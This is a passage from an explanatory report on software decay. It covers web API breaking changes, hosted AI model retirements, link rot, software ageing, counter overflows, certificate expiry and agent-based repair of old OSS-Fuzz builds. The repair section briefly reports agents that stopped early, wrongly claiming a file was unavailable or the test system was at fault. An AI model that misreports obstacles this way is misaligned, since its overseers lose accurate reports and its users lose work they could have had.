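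The breaking changes counted in the two percentages have different consequences. After a breaking release on Maven Central, the old release stays available. After a breaking change to a web API, clients can use the old version only if the provider keeps it running; otherwise, those that use the changed operations stop working. Yasmin and colleagues did not measure how long old versions stayed up. Their sample of breaking changes also comes from only six organisations, and 102 of the 133 affected APIs belong to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

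In 87.3% of the cases with a breaking change, the previous version's description contained no deprecation notice. The true share of unannounced changes may be higher, because the researchers counted any notice in the previous version, even if it concerned a different operation. It could also be lower, because providers may have announced some changes elsewhere. Changes without a notice affected a median of five operations, compared with ten for changes with one, so a client that uses only two or three operations could easily be unaffected.

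Even a proper deprecation notice is of little use to an unmaintained program. Of the 219 APIs with a deprecation, 214 never gave a date or version for the removal. Only three included a warning in their responses, where a program could detect it. The others relied on documentation, release notes, blogs and other channels that somebody has to read.

Deprecation is also a poor predictor that an operation will soon be removed. In Di Lauro's collection, developers later removed only 5.2% of the operations they had formally marked as deprecated. Most stayed in the API description until the last recorded version. A program that treated every deprecation as an imminent failure would raise many false alarms and still miss most removals.

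Neither study measures how often an entire service disappears. If a provider shuts down and its last API description stays on GitHub, the record looks the same as that of a stable API. Even a large provider may withdraw a popular service. Google officially discontinued its Translate API in December 2011, although it later brought it back. Twelve years after Li and colleagues' conference paper, a doctoral thesis by Serbout (2025), one of Di Lauro's co-authors, still described large-scale research on how web APIs evolve as lacking.

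### Changes that descriptions don't show

Suppose the exchange-rate service switches from reporting how many dollars a pound buys to reporting how many pounds a dollar buys. The address, request and answer format stay the same, so the OpenAPI descriptions from before and after the change would match. The bookkeeper's program would keep running and write wrong totals to the table.

Nobody seems to have measured how often providers make such changes. In *Web API Fragility* (2014), Espinha, Zaidman and Gross altered the responses that 48 Android apps received from web APIs, which can show how apps react to such changes but not how often real services make them. Providers' documentation may also omit such changes. The developers of one Netflix client converted its text to a different encoding for the new version of the API, presumably because Netflix had begun to require it, but Espinha and colleagues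 found no mention of this in Netflix's documentation.

Public collections also leave out most private APIs, such as those between a company's own systems or between two businesses under contract. Private APIs could last longer than public ones because the provider knows its clients, or they could change more often because one team can update both sides.

### The Taverna workflows

Old programs that depend on web services give more direct evidence of how often those services stop working for them. Taverna is a tool scientists use to build workflows, chains of steps that each pass their output to the next. Many steps call web services run by other institutions, such as biological databases. Scientists shared workflows for Taverna and other systems on a site called myExperiment, which held about 2,200 of them when Soiland-Reyes (2012) described it in *myExperiment 2.0*.

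Zhao, Gomez-Perez and colleagues tested 92 Taverna workflows from the site for *Why Workflows Break* (2012). Their conference slides report that 75% failed, including 91% of those from 2007 to 2009. Hettne, Wolstencroft and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the original study, put the figure at "as much as 80%" in *Best practices for workflow design*. Their figure, which is higher by only four or five workflows, counts workflows that ran but gave different results.

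According to *CodeR3* (2025), an article about a system for repairing workflows, the study attributed half of the decay to third-party web services or databases that had changed or were no longer available. The remaining causes were missing example data, a missing execution environment and insufficient descriptions. Some of those faults were probably there when the authors uploaded their workflows, as with the research code that lacked its data files.

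The workflows from 2007 to 2009 were about four years old when the researchers presented their results. If all of them had originally worked for other people, a 91% loss would mean a half-life of about 14 months. If third-party resources caused only half of those failures, and the services used by the other workflows all still worked, the half-life would be about four and a half years. The second figure is probably too long, because a workflow that stops for lack of example data never calls its later services.

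Both figures describe whole workflows, not single services. If a workflow called five services that failed independently, each service would have a half-life about five times as long as the workflow's. Many workflows may also have used the same few databases, so one closure could have broken several workflows.

Older workflows failed more often, which is consistent with decay, whereas age made little difference for the biomedical notebooks. The pattern is not conclusive, because early users of the site may also have documented their work less carefully. Zhao and colleagues expected their findings to apply to other workflow systems that rely largely on third-party resources. However, most of the services these workflows used came from research, and commercial providers with paying customers may behave differently.

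Hettne and colleagues kept their workflows going by planning monthly tests and answering e-mails from users who reported that a service was down. They chose services from a catalogue that marked each service's current condition with a green, yellow or red light. The light gave little information about a service's past reliability, and even less about how long it would last.

### Hosted AI models

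A hosted AI model runs on its provider's computers, and other programs use it through a web API. Providers replace these models often and announce exact retirement dates, so their lifetimes are easier to calculate than those of most web services. OpenAI warns on its deprecations page that "Software relying on OpenAI models may need occasional updates to keep working".

Many OpenAI models have a date in their name. The table shows the time from that date, taken as the release date, to the API shutdown date OpenAI announced. The July dates come from *Deprecation notice* and the December date from *Clarification needed*, both posts on OpenAI's developer forum.

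| Models | Date in name | API shutdown date | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o audio and realtime previews | 17 December 2024 | 23 July 2026 | 19 months |
| Two GPT-4o search previews and a computer-use preview | 11 March 2025 | 23 July 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4o mini text-to-speech | 20 March 2025 | 23 July 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |

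These nine models are not a random sample. Most were previews, which a provider might be expected to withdraw early, although GPT-5 was not a preview and has the same 16-month lifetime. The table also leaves out models with no shutdown date, some of which may last much longer, so the average lifetime across all OpenAI models could be higher. Other companies set their own schedules.

OpenAI usually gives several months' notice. The July shutdowns were part of a group that it planned to carry out over three to six months. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI announced on 3 June 2026 that it would shut down Agent Builder, a tool for assembling AI agents, on 30 November, 180 days later. It gave users of some older image models 182 days' notice.

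The recommended replacement can change during the notice period. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI advised users of `gpt-image-1-mini` to move to `gpt-image-2`, but a later version of the page recommended two models from the 2.6 series instead. Replacements also arrive quickly. *OpenAI API models*, a volunteer-maintained table on endoflife.date, lists GPT-6.1 Sol as released on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol 49 days later.

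All these dates concern the API. A company can remove a model from its API and keep it in its chat product, or the reverse, but only the API date matters to a program that uses the API. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that developers had about three months to move, while it remained unclear how long GPT-4o would stay available in consumer products.

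As with the removal of `append`, the risk jumps on a single date, when every program that requests the retired model fails. A program therefore lasts longer if its developer chose the model soon after its release. If a model is available for 16 months, a program that starts using it a year after release will work for only four.

A developer can sometimes avoid naming a dated model by using an alias, such as `gpt-5-mini`, which the provider can redirect to a newer model. In *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether that alias would keep working after the dated model's shutdown, and which model it would then reach. If a provider does redirect an alias, the program keeps getting answers, but from a model that nobody has tested it with. Like an unpinned package, the alias protects the program from the loss of a particular version but exposes it to changes in behaviour.

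## How fast web links and hosted files disappear

Programs also fetch files from ordinary web addresses, such as a dataset on a university server or an installer on a company's download page. These addresses usually have no version number or retirement date. Most of what is known about how long they last comes from studies of link rot, the failure of a web address to return the content it once did.

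### How researchers test old links

Researchers take web addresses that worked on a known date, request each one again later, and classify the results. A web server replies with a three-digit status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for "not found". If a whole site is gone, there may be no reply because its domain name no longer points to a server.

These studies have a known starting date, which gives them the baseline that many re-runs of research code lack, but researchers still have to decide which server responses count as dead. *When Online Content Disappears*, a Pew Research Center study (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), counted a page as gone only if its domain name no longer worked or its server returned one of nine error codes. It therefore counted "soft 404s", where the server reports success but shows an error message, as accessible. The researchers were cautious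 because many sites block automated requests but still let people in. For software, this rule understates the loss, since a program that a site blocks can't get its file either.

An address can also load normally but return different content, which *Scholarly Context Not Found* (Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2014) calls content drift. Some sites redirect requests for lost pages to their front page, and others to somewhere unrelated. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024) tested 27.3 million addresses and found 489 that redirected to the music video used in the rickrolling prank. A program requesting a file from one of them would have received a success code and a YouTube page.

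The longest-running sample shows that automated checks can overstate how many pages survive. In the mid-1990s, Wallace Koehler collected about 360 random web addresses, and he later reported a half-life of about two years. Automated checks found 34% of the pages still responding in February 2001 and almost the same share in May 2003, so the losses appeared to have stopped. By late 2013, 106 addresses (29%) still returned a success code. Oguz and Koehler (2016) examined those 106 in *URL Decay at Year 20* and found that 100 were invalid. Only two of the remaining six still responded in February 2015.

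If 106 pages had survived after about 18 years, the half-life would be about ten years, but six survivors imply a half-life of only three. The apparent stability between 2001 and 2003 may therefore be partly due to dead pages that still returned a response. Even the six surviving pages had changed substantially from the copies that Koehler printed in 1995.

### Losses by age

For the Pew study, Chapekis and her co-authors drew about 91,000 pages from each year between 2013 and 2023, using the archives of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies a large part of the web. When they tried to open the pages in October and November 2023, a quarter were gone. About 16% of the pages had disappeared from sites that still worked, and 9% were on sites that no longer existed.

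The table shows the losses for every second year and the half-life each would imply if the rate of loss were constant. Ages are approximate and start from the date of the crawl, which was usually in March or April.

| Year of crawl | Age when tested | Share gone | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.5 years | 8% | 4 years |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 22% | 7 years |
| 2019 | 4.5 years | 32% | 8 years |
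| 2017 | 6.5 years | 26% | 15 years |
| 2015 | 8.5 years | 31% | 16 years |
| 2013 | 10.5 years | 38% | 15 years |

Pages seem to disappear fastest early on. The 2013 pages had six more years to disappear than the 2019 pages, but the share lost was only six percentage points higher. The comparison is imperfect because each row contains different pages. A smaller share of the 2017 pages was lost than of the 2019 pages, so the samples must differ in more than age.

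Tweets are a cleaner test because Chapekis and colleagues followed the same tweets from the time of posting. About 10% disappeared within a week and 15% within a month, so the first week had twice as many losses as the rest of the month. About 6% of the tweets disappeared and later came back.

A mixture of fragile and durable pages would produce the pattern in the table. If 35% of pages had a half-life of a year and a half and the rest never disappeared, the collection would lose 7% of its pages after half a year, 24% after two and a half years, 31% after four and a half and 35% after ten and a half. These figures are close to the measured 8%, 22%, 32% and 38%. Real pages don't divide so neatly. This hypothetical collection would have no half-life, because it would never lose half its pages.

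A half-life measured on young pages is therefore a poor guide to how long pages that have already lasted five years will survive. Applying the 15-year half-life of the 2013 pages to new pages would also be misleading, because it implies a loss of about 2% in the first half-year, a quarter of what the study found for the 2023 pages.

Alam and Graham (2025) found a similar figure for old links in *Lost, but Preserved*. They tested about 88,000 outside links from *New York Times* pages published in 2013 and found 40% dead. Their sample contains only links from pages that the Internet Archive had saved, so it may not be typical even of that newspaper.

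### Why published half-lives differ

Garg and colleagues report much shorter lives for web addresses. They studied addresses first saved between 1996 and 2021 by the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. Only 35.3% still led to a working page in 2023. The half-life was nine years for root pages (the front pages of websites) and one year for deep links (links to anything further inside a site).

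The difference between the two groups is probably real, but both half-lives are too short for web pages in general because the calculation used only pages that had already disappeared. If 60 of 100 pages have disappeared, the median lifespan of those 60 is the time it took to lose 30 pages, but a half-life is the time it takes to lose 50.

The same problem affects a comparison between old and new sites. Root pages first saved between 2012 and 2021 had a median lifespan of 2.6 years, compared with 8.8 years for all root pages. Newer sites may well close sooner, but the 2.6-year median leaves out the long-lived pages from that period because they are still alive. A page first saved in 2012 that was dead by 2023 can't have lasted more than about 11 years.

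University pages also seem to turn over quickly. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) compares 15 crawls of German university websites and estimates that about 27% of addresses drop out each year, which implies a half-life of 2.2 years. The estimate accounts for pages that each crawl misses, but an address that still works can drop out because no other page links to it any more. The crawls ended in December 2021, so the data are older than the publication date suggests.

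### Links in scientific papers

Klein and colleagues examined more than 3.5 million articles published between 1997 and 2012 and tested over a million links to web resources other than articles, such as project websites and software. *Reference rot in web-based scholarly communication and link decoration* (Klein and Van de Sompel, 2015) reports the share of links that no longer worked.

| Source of the articles | Dead links, articles from 2005 | Dead links, articles from 2012 |
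|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 18% | 13% |
| Elsevier | 41% | 22% |
| PubMed Central | 36% | 14% |

For arXiv, a store of preprints mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, losses rose by only five percentage points over seven more years. This again suggests that the losses come early, though the other two collections show a steadier decline. Some of the early losses may be links that authors mistyped or that pointed to pages already gone, rather than links that decayed. Klein and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some links in biomedical articles were dead two days after publication.

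The study's best-known result is that one in five articles has "reference rot". An article counts as affected if any of its links is dead, leads to a changed page, or has no archived copy from within 14 days of publication. About 75% of the links had no such copy, so an article could count as affected even if all its links still worked and led to unchanged pages.

*Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up study, measured content drift directly and found that three out of four references led to changed content. A blog post about the results, *reference rot is worse than you think* (2016), reports that only about 25% of the resources linked from 2012 articles were unchanged by August 2015. For arXiv articles from 2003 to 2005, the share was about 10%. Content drift therefore seems far more common than dead links, though many of the changes may be trivial.

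### Links inside software

For *9.6 Million Links in Source Code Comments*, Hata, Treude and colleagues (2019) collected links from 25,925 active projects on GitHub. The links appeared in comments, the notes programmers write in code for human readers. Of the 382,650 different addresses, 9.1% returned a 404 error. In a hand-checked sample, 37% of links to sites that appeared only once in the collection were dead or inaccessible, compared with 7% for the most common sites.

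The 9.1% figure can't be converted into a yearly rate because the links vary in age. It also includes addresses that never worked, such as typing errors and invented examples. Developers rarely maintain these links and had revised fewer than 10% of those sampled.

Hata and colleagues also downloaded the sampled pages twice, ten days apart. Of the 1,034 pages they could download the first time, 155 had changed, but 125 of those changes were automatic, such as a new visitor count. A few changes mattered to developers. For instance, the download page of Taskwarrior, a to-do list program, first said that the program came as standard with Cygwin, a set of Unix tools for Windows. Ten days later, it said that Cygwin was no longer supported.

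Dead links in a program's comments affect only people who later try to understand or repair it, because computers ignore comments when they run code. Dead links in scientific papers don't affect running programs either. A running program is affected if it requests a dead address itself, but a dead download address in a build recipe matters only at the next rebuild.

Code repositories cited in papers seem to last longer than most web pages. *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025) cites a study in which 93.98% of them were still online. But a repository that is still online may not contain the version the paper used. If the owner has deleted a repository, the effect depends on whether anything still downloads from it.

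### Why link rot is a poor guide to software failure

Most lost web pages are news stories, product pages and other material that no program needs. The large studies of web pages also provide little evidence about the files that programs do need. Garg and colleagues deliberately limited their sample to web pages, which excluded images and scripts and would also have excluded installers.

In the Guix test by Courtès and colleagues, 8.5% of the source downloads disappeared from their original addresses or changed in just under five years. Over a similar period, 32% of the pages in Pew's 2019 sample disappeared. Applying the page rate to source code would have overstated the loss almost fourfold, even though the Guix test was stricter and counted any change to a file as a failure.

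However, the percentage of dead links doesn't measure how important each lost file is. Even a low loss rate can do a lot of damage if many builds need the same file, as dozens of OSS-Fuzz builds needed the missing netCDF archive.

Losses also tend to cluster. In the Pew study, 5% of the outside links on news pages were dead. The median page had 20 such links, and Pew tested about half of them. If links failed independently, about 40% of pages with ten tested links would have had at least one dead link. Pew found at least one on 23% of all pages. Pages with few links explain part of the gap, but dead links are probably also concentrated on certain pages, for example because a page is old or links several times to the same defunct site. A program that needs ten files may likewise be less likely to break than it would be if files disappeared independently.

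Content drift can matter more to a build than to a reader. A reader may not mind a new page layout, but a build that checks a file's hash will stop if a single character has changed. Without the check, the build may continue with the wrong file.

### What archives can recover

Alam and Graham, who both work at the Internet Archive, looked up all 5.4 million addresses from the Pew study in the Wayback Machine. About 26% of the addresses were dead, made up of 16% that had an archived copy and about 10% that did not. Another 18% were still online but not archived.

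The overall recovery rate is somewhat inflated because the Wayback Machine has recently been importing pages from Common Crawl, which also supplied Pew's sample. As a result, almost all the dead pages from the last three years seem recoverable. The 2013 pages are a better test. Of the 38% that were dead, the archive had copies of well under half, so about 23% of that year's pages were missing from both the live web and the archive. The recovery rate also includes copies from any date, which may not contain what an old program or paper relied on.

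Software Heritage is better suited to code because it keeps a project's full history. In June 2012, a paper about Parmap, a software library, linked to the library's code on the hosting site Gitorious. The site later closed, and every project's address stopped working. According to *Referencing Source Code Artifacts* (2020), Software Heritage had already copied all of Gitorious, so Parmap and its development history can still be recovered.

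Archives do not hold every repository, however. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023) describes the archive as collecting all publicly available source code, but it held only 68.39% of the repositories in the study cited by the UK paper. Web archives had at least one copy of 81.43% of them, though a saved copy may show a repository's front page without all its files.

Even if an archive has a copy of a missing file, a program that requests the old address will fail unless somebody changes the address or the program has a fallback like the one in Guix. For ordinary web links, Klein and Van de Sompel propose storing the original address with the address of an archived copy and the date the link was made. If the archived copy was unavailable, software could then search another archive for a copy from around that date.

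## What stops programs that are left running untouched

Failure rates from rebuilds and re-runs don't apply to a program that is already running and nobody reinstalls. Changes to the remote services it calls can still stop it. Most of what is known about other causes comes from incident reports and from laboratory tests lasting a day or two. An incident report can show that a fault exists and how long it takes to appear, but not how common it is.

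### Software ageing

Reliability researchers use "software ageing" to mean a program's gradual deterioration as it runs, which Parnas called "kidney failure". Castelli and colleagues (2001, *IBM Journal of Research and Development*) list typical causes, including memory leaks, unreleased file locks, corrupted data and accumulated rounding errors. They cite an early report of telephone-billing programs that crashed or hung after running for some time.

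A memory leak occurs when a program keeps taking memory from the operating system without returning it. If the machine has M megabytes to spare and the program leaks r megabytes an hour, memory runs out after about M/r hours. The leak is very unlikely to stop the program before then and almost certain to stop it afterwards, so a constant failure rate describes the risk badly. Disks fill up in the same way. A program that writes 50 MB of logs a day will fill 40 GB of free space in 800 days.

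Most experiments measure how fast memory use grows and stop long before anything fails. *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems* (Cotroneo and Cukic, 2026) tested programs that load a language model and answer requests to it. Six set-ups each ran the same small model for 36 hours under a steady stream of artificial requests. Memory use grew in all six. The slowest leak was 1.8 KB an hour, in a recent version of the serving program vLLM. The fastest was 157 KB an hour, in an older vLLM engine running inside Nvidia's Triton server.

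On a machine with 1 GB to spare, the fastest leak would take about nine months to exhaust the memory and the slowest about 63 years. These projections extrapolate far beyond a day and a half of data. The 95% interval for the fastest leak runs from 33 to 228 KB an hour, so exhausting the memory could take anywhere from six months to three and a half years. Cotroneo and Cukic also ran each set-up only once, and in the fastest case memory rose in jumps of several megabytes instead of steadily.

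None of the programs crashed, and their response times hardly changed, so somebody who monitored only response times would have had no warning of the leak. One server leaked faster when it had few requests (103 KB an hour) than when it had more than it could handle (about 31 KB an hour), so the leak seems to depend more on elapsed time than on work done. This may not hold for other software. *A comprehensive model for software rejuvenation*, which uses measurements from the UNIX operating system, treats a machine's workload as one of the things that determine how its resources run down.

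Other kinds of software show similar trends. At Fermilab, an American particle-physics laboratory, the control systems' use of memory and processor time rose linearly, according to *Optimizing System Quality of Service through Rejuvenation for Long-Running Applications* (2018). In *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (2025), Santos, Andrade and Natella tested four applications written by language models, in 50-hour runs, and found signs of ageing in all four. Some human-written programs aged as badly or worse in a later comparison, *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026), although they weren't exact equivalents of the generated ones.

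The usual remedy is to restart the program before it fails. *Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) proposed doing this regularly, when a server is least busy, so that it starts again from a clean internal state. *A Comprehensive Study on Software Aging across Android Versions and Vendors* (2020) measured the benefit on phones by timing how long it took for a screen in an app to become 200 milliseconds slower to open than at first. For screens that had been slowing down, rejuvenation lengthened that time by 87% on average, so it postponed the problem without removing it.

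A timer can restart a program with nobody present, but restarting doesn't empty a disk full of old logs. Restarting can also stop a program that would have kept running, because the program may fail to start if something on the machine, such as a driver, has changed since it last started.

### Counters that run out

Some faults take a fixed time to appear. A 32-bit counter can hold 2^32 different values, or about 4.29 billion. If it counts milliseconds, it runs out after

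2^32 / (1,000 × 86,400) = 49.7 days,

and then starts again from zero. Windows has a function that returns such a count of the time since the computer started, and Microsoft's *GetTickCount function (sysinfoapi.h)* warns programmers that it wraps around. It recommends a 64-bit version, which would last for over 500 million years.

Wrapping around does no harm if the program allows for it. But suppose a program checks the counter once a second, waiting for it to reach 4,294,967,000. If one check comes half a second too early, the counter will have wrapped around to 204 by the next check, and the program will keep waiting for almost another 49.7 days.

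According to Microsoft's *Computer Hangs After 49.7 Days*, Windows 95 and Windows 98 could stop responding after 49.7 days of continuous use because of a timing algorithm in one system file. The article doesn't mention an overflow, but that is very likely the cause, because a 32-bit count of milliseconds overflows after the same length of time. Microsoft's fix for Windows 98 is dated June 1999. Perhaps few home computers of the time ran for seven weeks without a restart.

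The Boeing 787 had a similar fault with a longer fuse. In a directive published in the Federal Register (2015), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that a counter in the aircraft's generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. The unit would then switch to a failsafe mode and stop supplying electricity. The FAA didn't describe the counter, but a signed 32-bit count of hundredths of a second fits. A signed number uses one of its bits for the plus or minus sign, which leaves 2^31 values from zero upwards, and

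2^31 / (100 × 86,400) = 248.6 days.

The 787 has four main control units, but if the crew or mechanics had switched them all on at the same time, the fault would make them all fail together. The aircraft would then lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight.

Boeing discovered the problem in laboratory testing. The FAA ordered airlines to switch off the power at least every 120 days, which it estimated would take an hour and cost $85. The interval left some margin, since an airline that missed one deadline would reach the next on day 240. Until corrected software was available, the aircraft's safety depended on someone remembering to do this. Boeing then wrote that software, and the FAA proposed making it compulsory in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2017). FlightGlobal reported that the resulting order covered 55 aircraft registered in the United States.

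### Failures on a fixed date

Restarting a program doesn't reset a counter that starts from a calendar date. Many older programs and file formats store time as the number of seconds since the beginning of 1970, in a signed 32-bit number. That number reaches its maximum at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later, an affected program will typically read the date as December 1901. Programs that calculate future dates can fail sooner. One that calculates the end date of a 15-year loan has had the problem since January 2023.

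Certificates also cause failures on fixed dates. When a program connects securely to a website, the site presents a certificate to prove its identity. An organisation called a certificate authority has signed that certificate, usually through an intermediate certificate, and the chain of signatures leads back to a root certificate. The program accepts the chain if that root is on its list of trusted roots. All these certificates have expiry dates.

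Let's Encrypt is a free certificate authority that was serving nearly 192 million websites by early 2020, according to Dark Reading's *Companies Face Issues as Let's Encrypt Root Certificate Expires* (2021). When it started, few devices trusted its own root certificate, ISRG Root X1, so it relied on an older one that almost every device trusted, DST Root CA X3. That older root expired on 30 September 2021.

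Let's Encrypt's *DST Root CA X3 Expiration (September 2021)* explains why a device's age mattered. Software updates had added the new root to most devices years before, but a device that no longer received updates, such as an iPhone 4, had only the old one. Older Android phones were an exception because they don't check whether a root has expired. Let's Encrypt obtained a signature from the old root that was valid past the root's own expiration, and included it in the certificate chain that websites presented by default.

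That solution broke other clients. Many programs make secure connections through the OpenSSL library, whose 1.0 versions reject a chain that includes an expired root even if they trust the new root and could have ignored the old one. The table gives the outcomes Let's Encrypt predicted in *OpenSSL Client Compatibility Changes for Let’s Encrypt Certificates*.

| Client | Accepts the default chain after the change? |
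|---|---|
| Android 7.1.1 or later | Yes |
| Android 4.0 to 7.1 | Yes, through the special signature |
| Android before 4.0 | No |
| OpenSSL 1.1 or later, with the new root | Yes |
| OpenSSL 1.0, with the new root | No |
| Any OpenSSL without the new root | No |

The OpenSSL developers had fixed the fault more than four years earlier, in version 1.1.0. A website's owner could also choose a shorter certificate chain that the old OpenSSL versions accepted, but the site would then lose support for the old Android phones. The owner of an outdated device could fix the problem only by updating it.

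The security researcher Scott Helme recorded the resulting failures. Google Cloud Monitoring reported that servers with Let's Encrypt certificates were down, and Microsoft's Azure Application Gateway stopped connecting to them. Helme also lists problems at Shopify, Xero, Heroku and Cloudflare, among others. He attributes most of the trouble to outdated software, mainly OpenSSL. These companies had plenty of engineers, and SecurityWeek reported that Let's Encrypt had started warning its users nearly a year before. Helme's list covers only known incidents, so it doesn't show what share of devices failed.

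Up-to-date devices, including current iPhones and Macs, also had trouble connecting to some servers. Those servers were still sending an intermediate certificate that had expired the day before, at 19:21:40 UTC on 29 September. They should have picked up a replacement months earlier, since Let's Encrypt's website certificates lasted 90 days and each renewal came with the right intermediate. Microsoft's web server, IIS, apparently kept using the old intermediate until somebody restarted it.

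An untended website with such certificates therefore needs automatic renewal to last even three months. A program that only connects to other sites can run longer, because root certificates typically last 20 to 25 years. But it can fail before any of its roots expire if a service it uses switches to a root newer than the program's list of trusted ones. The bookkeeper's program could stop receiving exchange rates this way, and a stored image wouldn't help if it contained the same old list.

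### Machines that run for years

People have little reason to write about programs that run for years without trouble. One long run was reported only because it ended in an odd fault. In *MSDN Forum* (2021), a developer asked why the millisecond count on a Windows Server 2016 machine had dropped to zero after a last reading of 2,684,348,122, well short of the maximum.

Microsoft describes a separate fault in which the count resets after about 776 days on machines whose system timer ticks every 15.6 milliseconds. Microsoft doesn't give the cause, but it appears to be another 32-bit counter, because 2^32 ticks take 776.7 days if a tick is exactly 1/64 of a second. By then the millisecond count has wrapped around 15 times and stands at 2,684,354,560, about six seconds beyond the developer's last reading. The machine had therefore probably run without a restart since 2019 or earlier.

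The fault affected Windows versions from Windows 8 and Windows Server 2012 onwards, and Microsoft fixed it only in Windows 11 version 24H2 and Windows Server 2025. Faults that take two years to appear are hard to find by testing, so a program that runs much longer than its developers ran it may develop problems nobody has seen.

The developer's machine wasn't entirely neglected. The count shows that nobody restarted it, but somebody may have cleared its disk or repaired the program, and somebody was certainly reading the output. The banks' old COBOL programs weren't entirely neglected either. Both cases involve a stable platform. But many security updates to an operating system take effect only after a restart, so avoiding restarts leaves a machine without their protection.

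Even a long list of such machines wouldn't give a survival rate. A thousand servers with five years of uptime could be what remains of 2,000 or of ten million. To measure survival, researchers would have to list every machine running on a certain day and follow them all. If someone switched a machine off for another reason, such as an office move, the researchers would have to stop counting it from then on without recording a failure.

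### When the hardware fails

Hardware failure is easier to study than software failure, because a company with thousands of identical disks can count how many fail each year. According to the Fermilab paper, hardware wear usually takes longer to show than software ageing, and software causes more outages. That comparison depends on someone being there to make repairs. On an untended machine, an automatic restart can clear many software faults, but nobody is there to replace a failed disk.

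Failure records from a large fleet can show frequent failures even when each machine lasts a long time. Suppose each accelerator, a chip that runs AI models, has a 5% chance of failing in a year. A job that needs 1,000 of them at once will stop about once a week, but a program that needs only one has a half-life of 13.5 years. The 13.5-year figure is optimistic for any part that wears out, because it assumes the chance of failure stays at 5% every year.

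Spare parts also help less if nobody replaces the ones that fail. If two disks hold the same data and each independently has a 2% chance of failing per year, the chance of losing both within ten years is about 3.3%. If somebody replaced each failed disk within a week, the data would be lost only if the other disk failed during that week, and the ten-year risk would be about 0.02%. Data-loss rates from staffed data centres can therefore be a poor guide to how long the same equipment would keep data safe unattended.

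Some hardware faults persist after a software restart even though the part isn't dead. *Xid 62 GSP Watchdog Timeout on RTX 5080 during high-context LLM inference* (2026) is an owner's account of an Nvidia graphics card that ran a language model for more than 40 days without trouble after an earlier fault. The card then stopped responding properly and held on to most of its memory, although no program was visibly using it. Reloading the driver cleared the memory briefly before the error returned, and restarting the computer through software didn't fix it. This is only one card, and it may have been defective. But if such a fault clears only when the power is cut, a program on that machine can't recover unless the machine has a power switch that software can control.

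## How much decayed software AI agents can repair

Many of the failures described so far need only a small fix, such as updating a download address or replacing `append` with `concat`. An AI agent that can run commands and edit files might make these fixes itself, and several research groups have tested how often agents succeed.

### One error after another

In most of these trials, the agent runs the build or program, reads the error, edits the code or its environment, and runs it again. If a different error appears, the agent keeps its earlier edits and works on the new error.

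The loop is necessary because the first error often hides others, as in the rebuild studies. If an agent has an independent 80% chance of fixing each error, it will restore 80% of the builds with one error but only about 51% of those with three.

An agent also needs a way to tell when it has finished. Some trials only require the build to complete, while others require the program to pass its old tests or reproduce an old result. Bad repairs can pass a weak test, so the success rates below depend partly on how strict the test was.

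### Old OSS-Fuzz builds

Nourry and Higo tested repair on the OSS-Fuzz cases, about 70% of which no longer completed. Their system, Relay, could change Dockerfiles, build scripts, package settings and download addresses, but not the program's source code.

Relay first tries stored repair rules. A language model writes each rule after reading the logs of several similar failures. In one group, for example, builds needed missing versions of the Rust toolchain. The rule finds the missing version's name in the error message and installs that version, and it restored 22 cases in seven projects. Relay keeps a new rule only if it restores a build or gets it far enough to reveal a different error. Relay can then reuse the rule without calling the model again.

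Rules helped restore 469 of the 2,451 cases that Relay attempted (19%). Relay restored 238 of them in two weeks without human help, for $53 in model calls. Some of the restored cases would have built anyway, since about half of the builds that succeeded with a repair in the paired check described earlier also succeeded without it.

To compare rules with agents, Nourry and Higo took cases that the rules had restored, rebuilt them without a repair, and kept the first 50 that still failed. They also tested agents on 57 cases that the rules had failed to repair.

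| Repair method | Restored, of 50 cases the rules had restored before | Restored, of 57 cases the rules had left broken |
|---|---|---|
| Stored rules | 30 | |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26 | 16 (28.1%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | | 14 (24.6%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24 | 10 (17.5%) |
| Rules, then Qwen3.8-27B | 39 (estimate) | |
| Rules, then GPT-5.6 Terra | 37 (estimate) | |

The two Qwen models ran on the researchers' own computers, and OpenAI hosted Terra. No difference between individual methods was statistically significant. The combined figures are estimates because the agents started from the original failure rather than from where the rules had stopped.

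The choice of the 50 cases favours the rules, yet the rules failed on 20 cases that they had restored before, so a repair that works once may not work again. Nourry and Higo don't explain the failures. Something outside the builds may have changed again, or some of the earlier successes may have been luck.

The 57 harder cases may also overstate what agents can repair after the rules have failed, because the sample left out cases that needed a file known to be unavailable. Between them, the three models restored 20 of the 57, so running all three would have restored more than running only the best one. The old crashing input still crashed only 10 of Qwen3.8's 16 restored builds. This doesn't necessarily mean the repairs were bad, since the input crashed only about half of the builds that recovered without any repair.

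Nourry and Higo set aside 400 cases that Relay had never attempted, and the stored rules restored none of them. In 376 cases, no rule matched the error. This was a hard test because the cases came from what was left after Relay had worked through many of the most promising groups of failures.

A stronger model didn't help on a small subset of the 57 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 12 runs and restored four cases, all of which another model had also restored. OpenAI refused a thirteenth case under its cybersecurity policy. Twelve runs are too few to show whether stronger models are better at this work, especially since many of Sol's runs reached the token limit. (Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes.)

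The limits on the agents probably lowered their scores. The agents had no web access, so they couldn't search for a missing file's new address, and they had at most five builds and 600,000 tokens per case. The token limit ended 11 of Qwen3.8's 57 runs, 19 of Terra's and 26 of Qwen3.6's. Agents also sometimes gave up too soon. In 28 cases, a model stopped because it believed a file was unavailable or the test system was at fault, but another model repaired the software in three of those cases.

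### Kaggle notebooks

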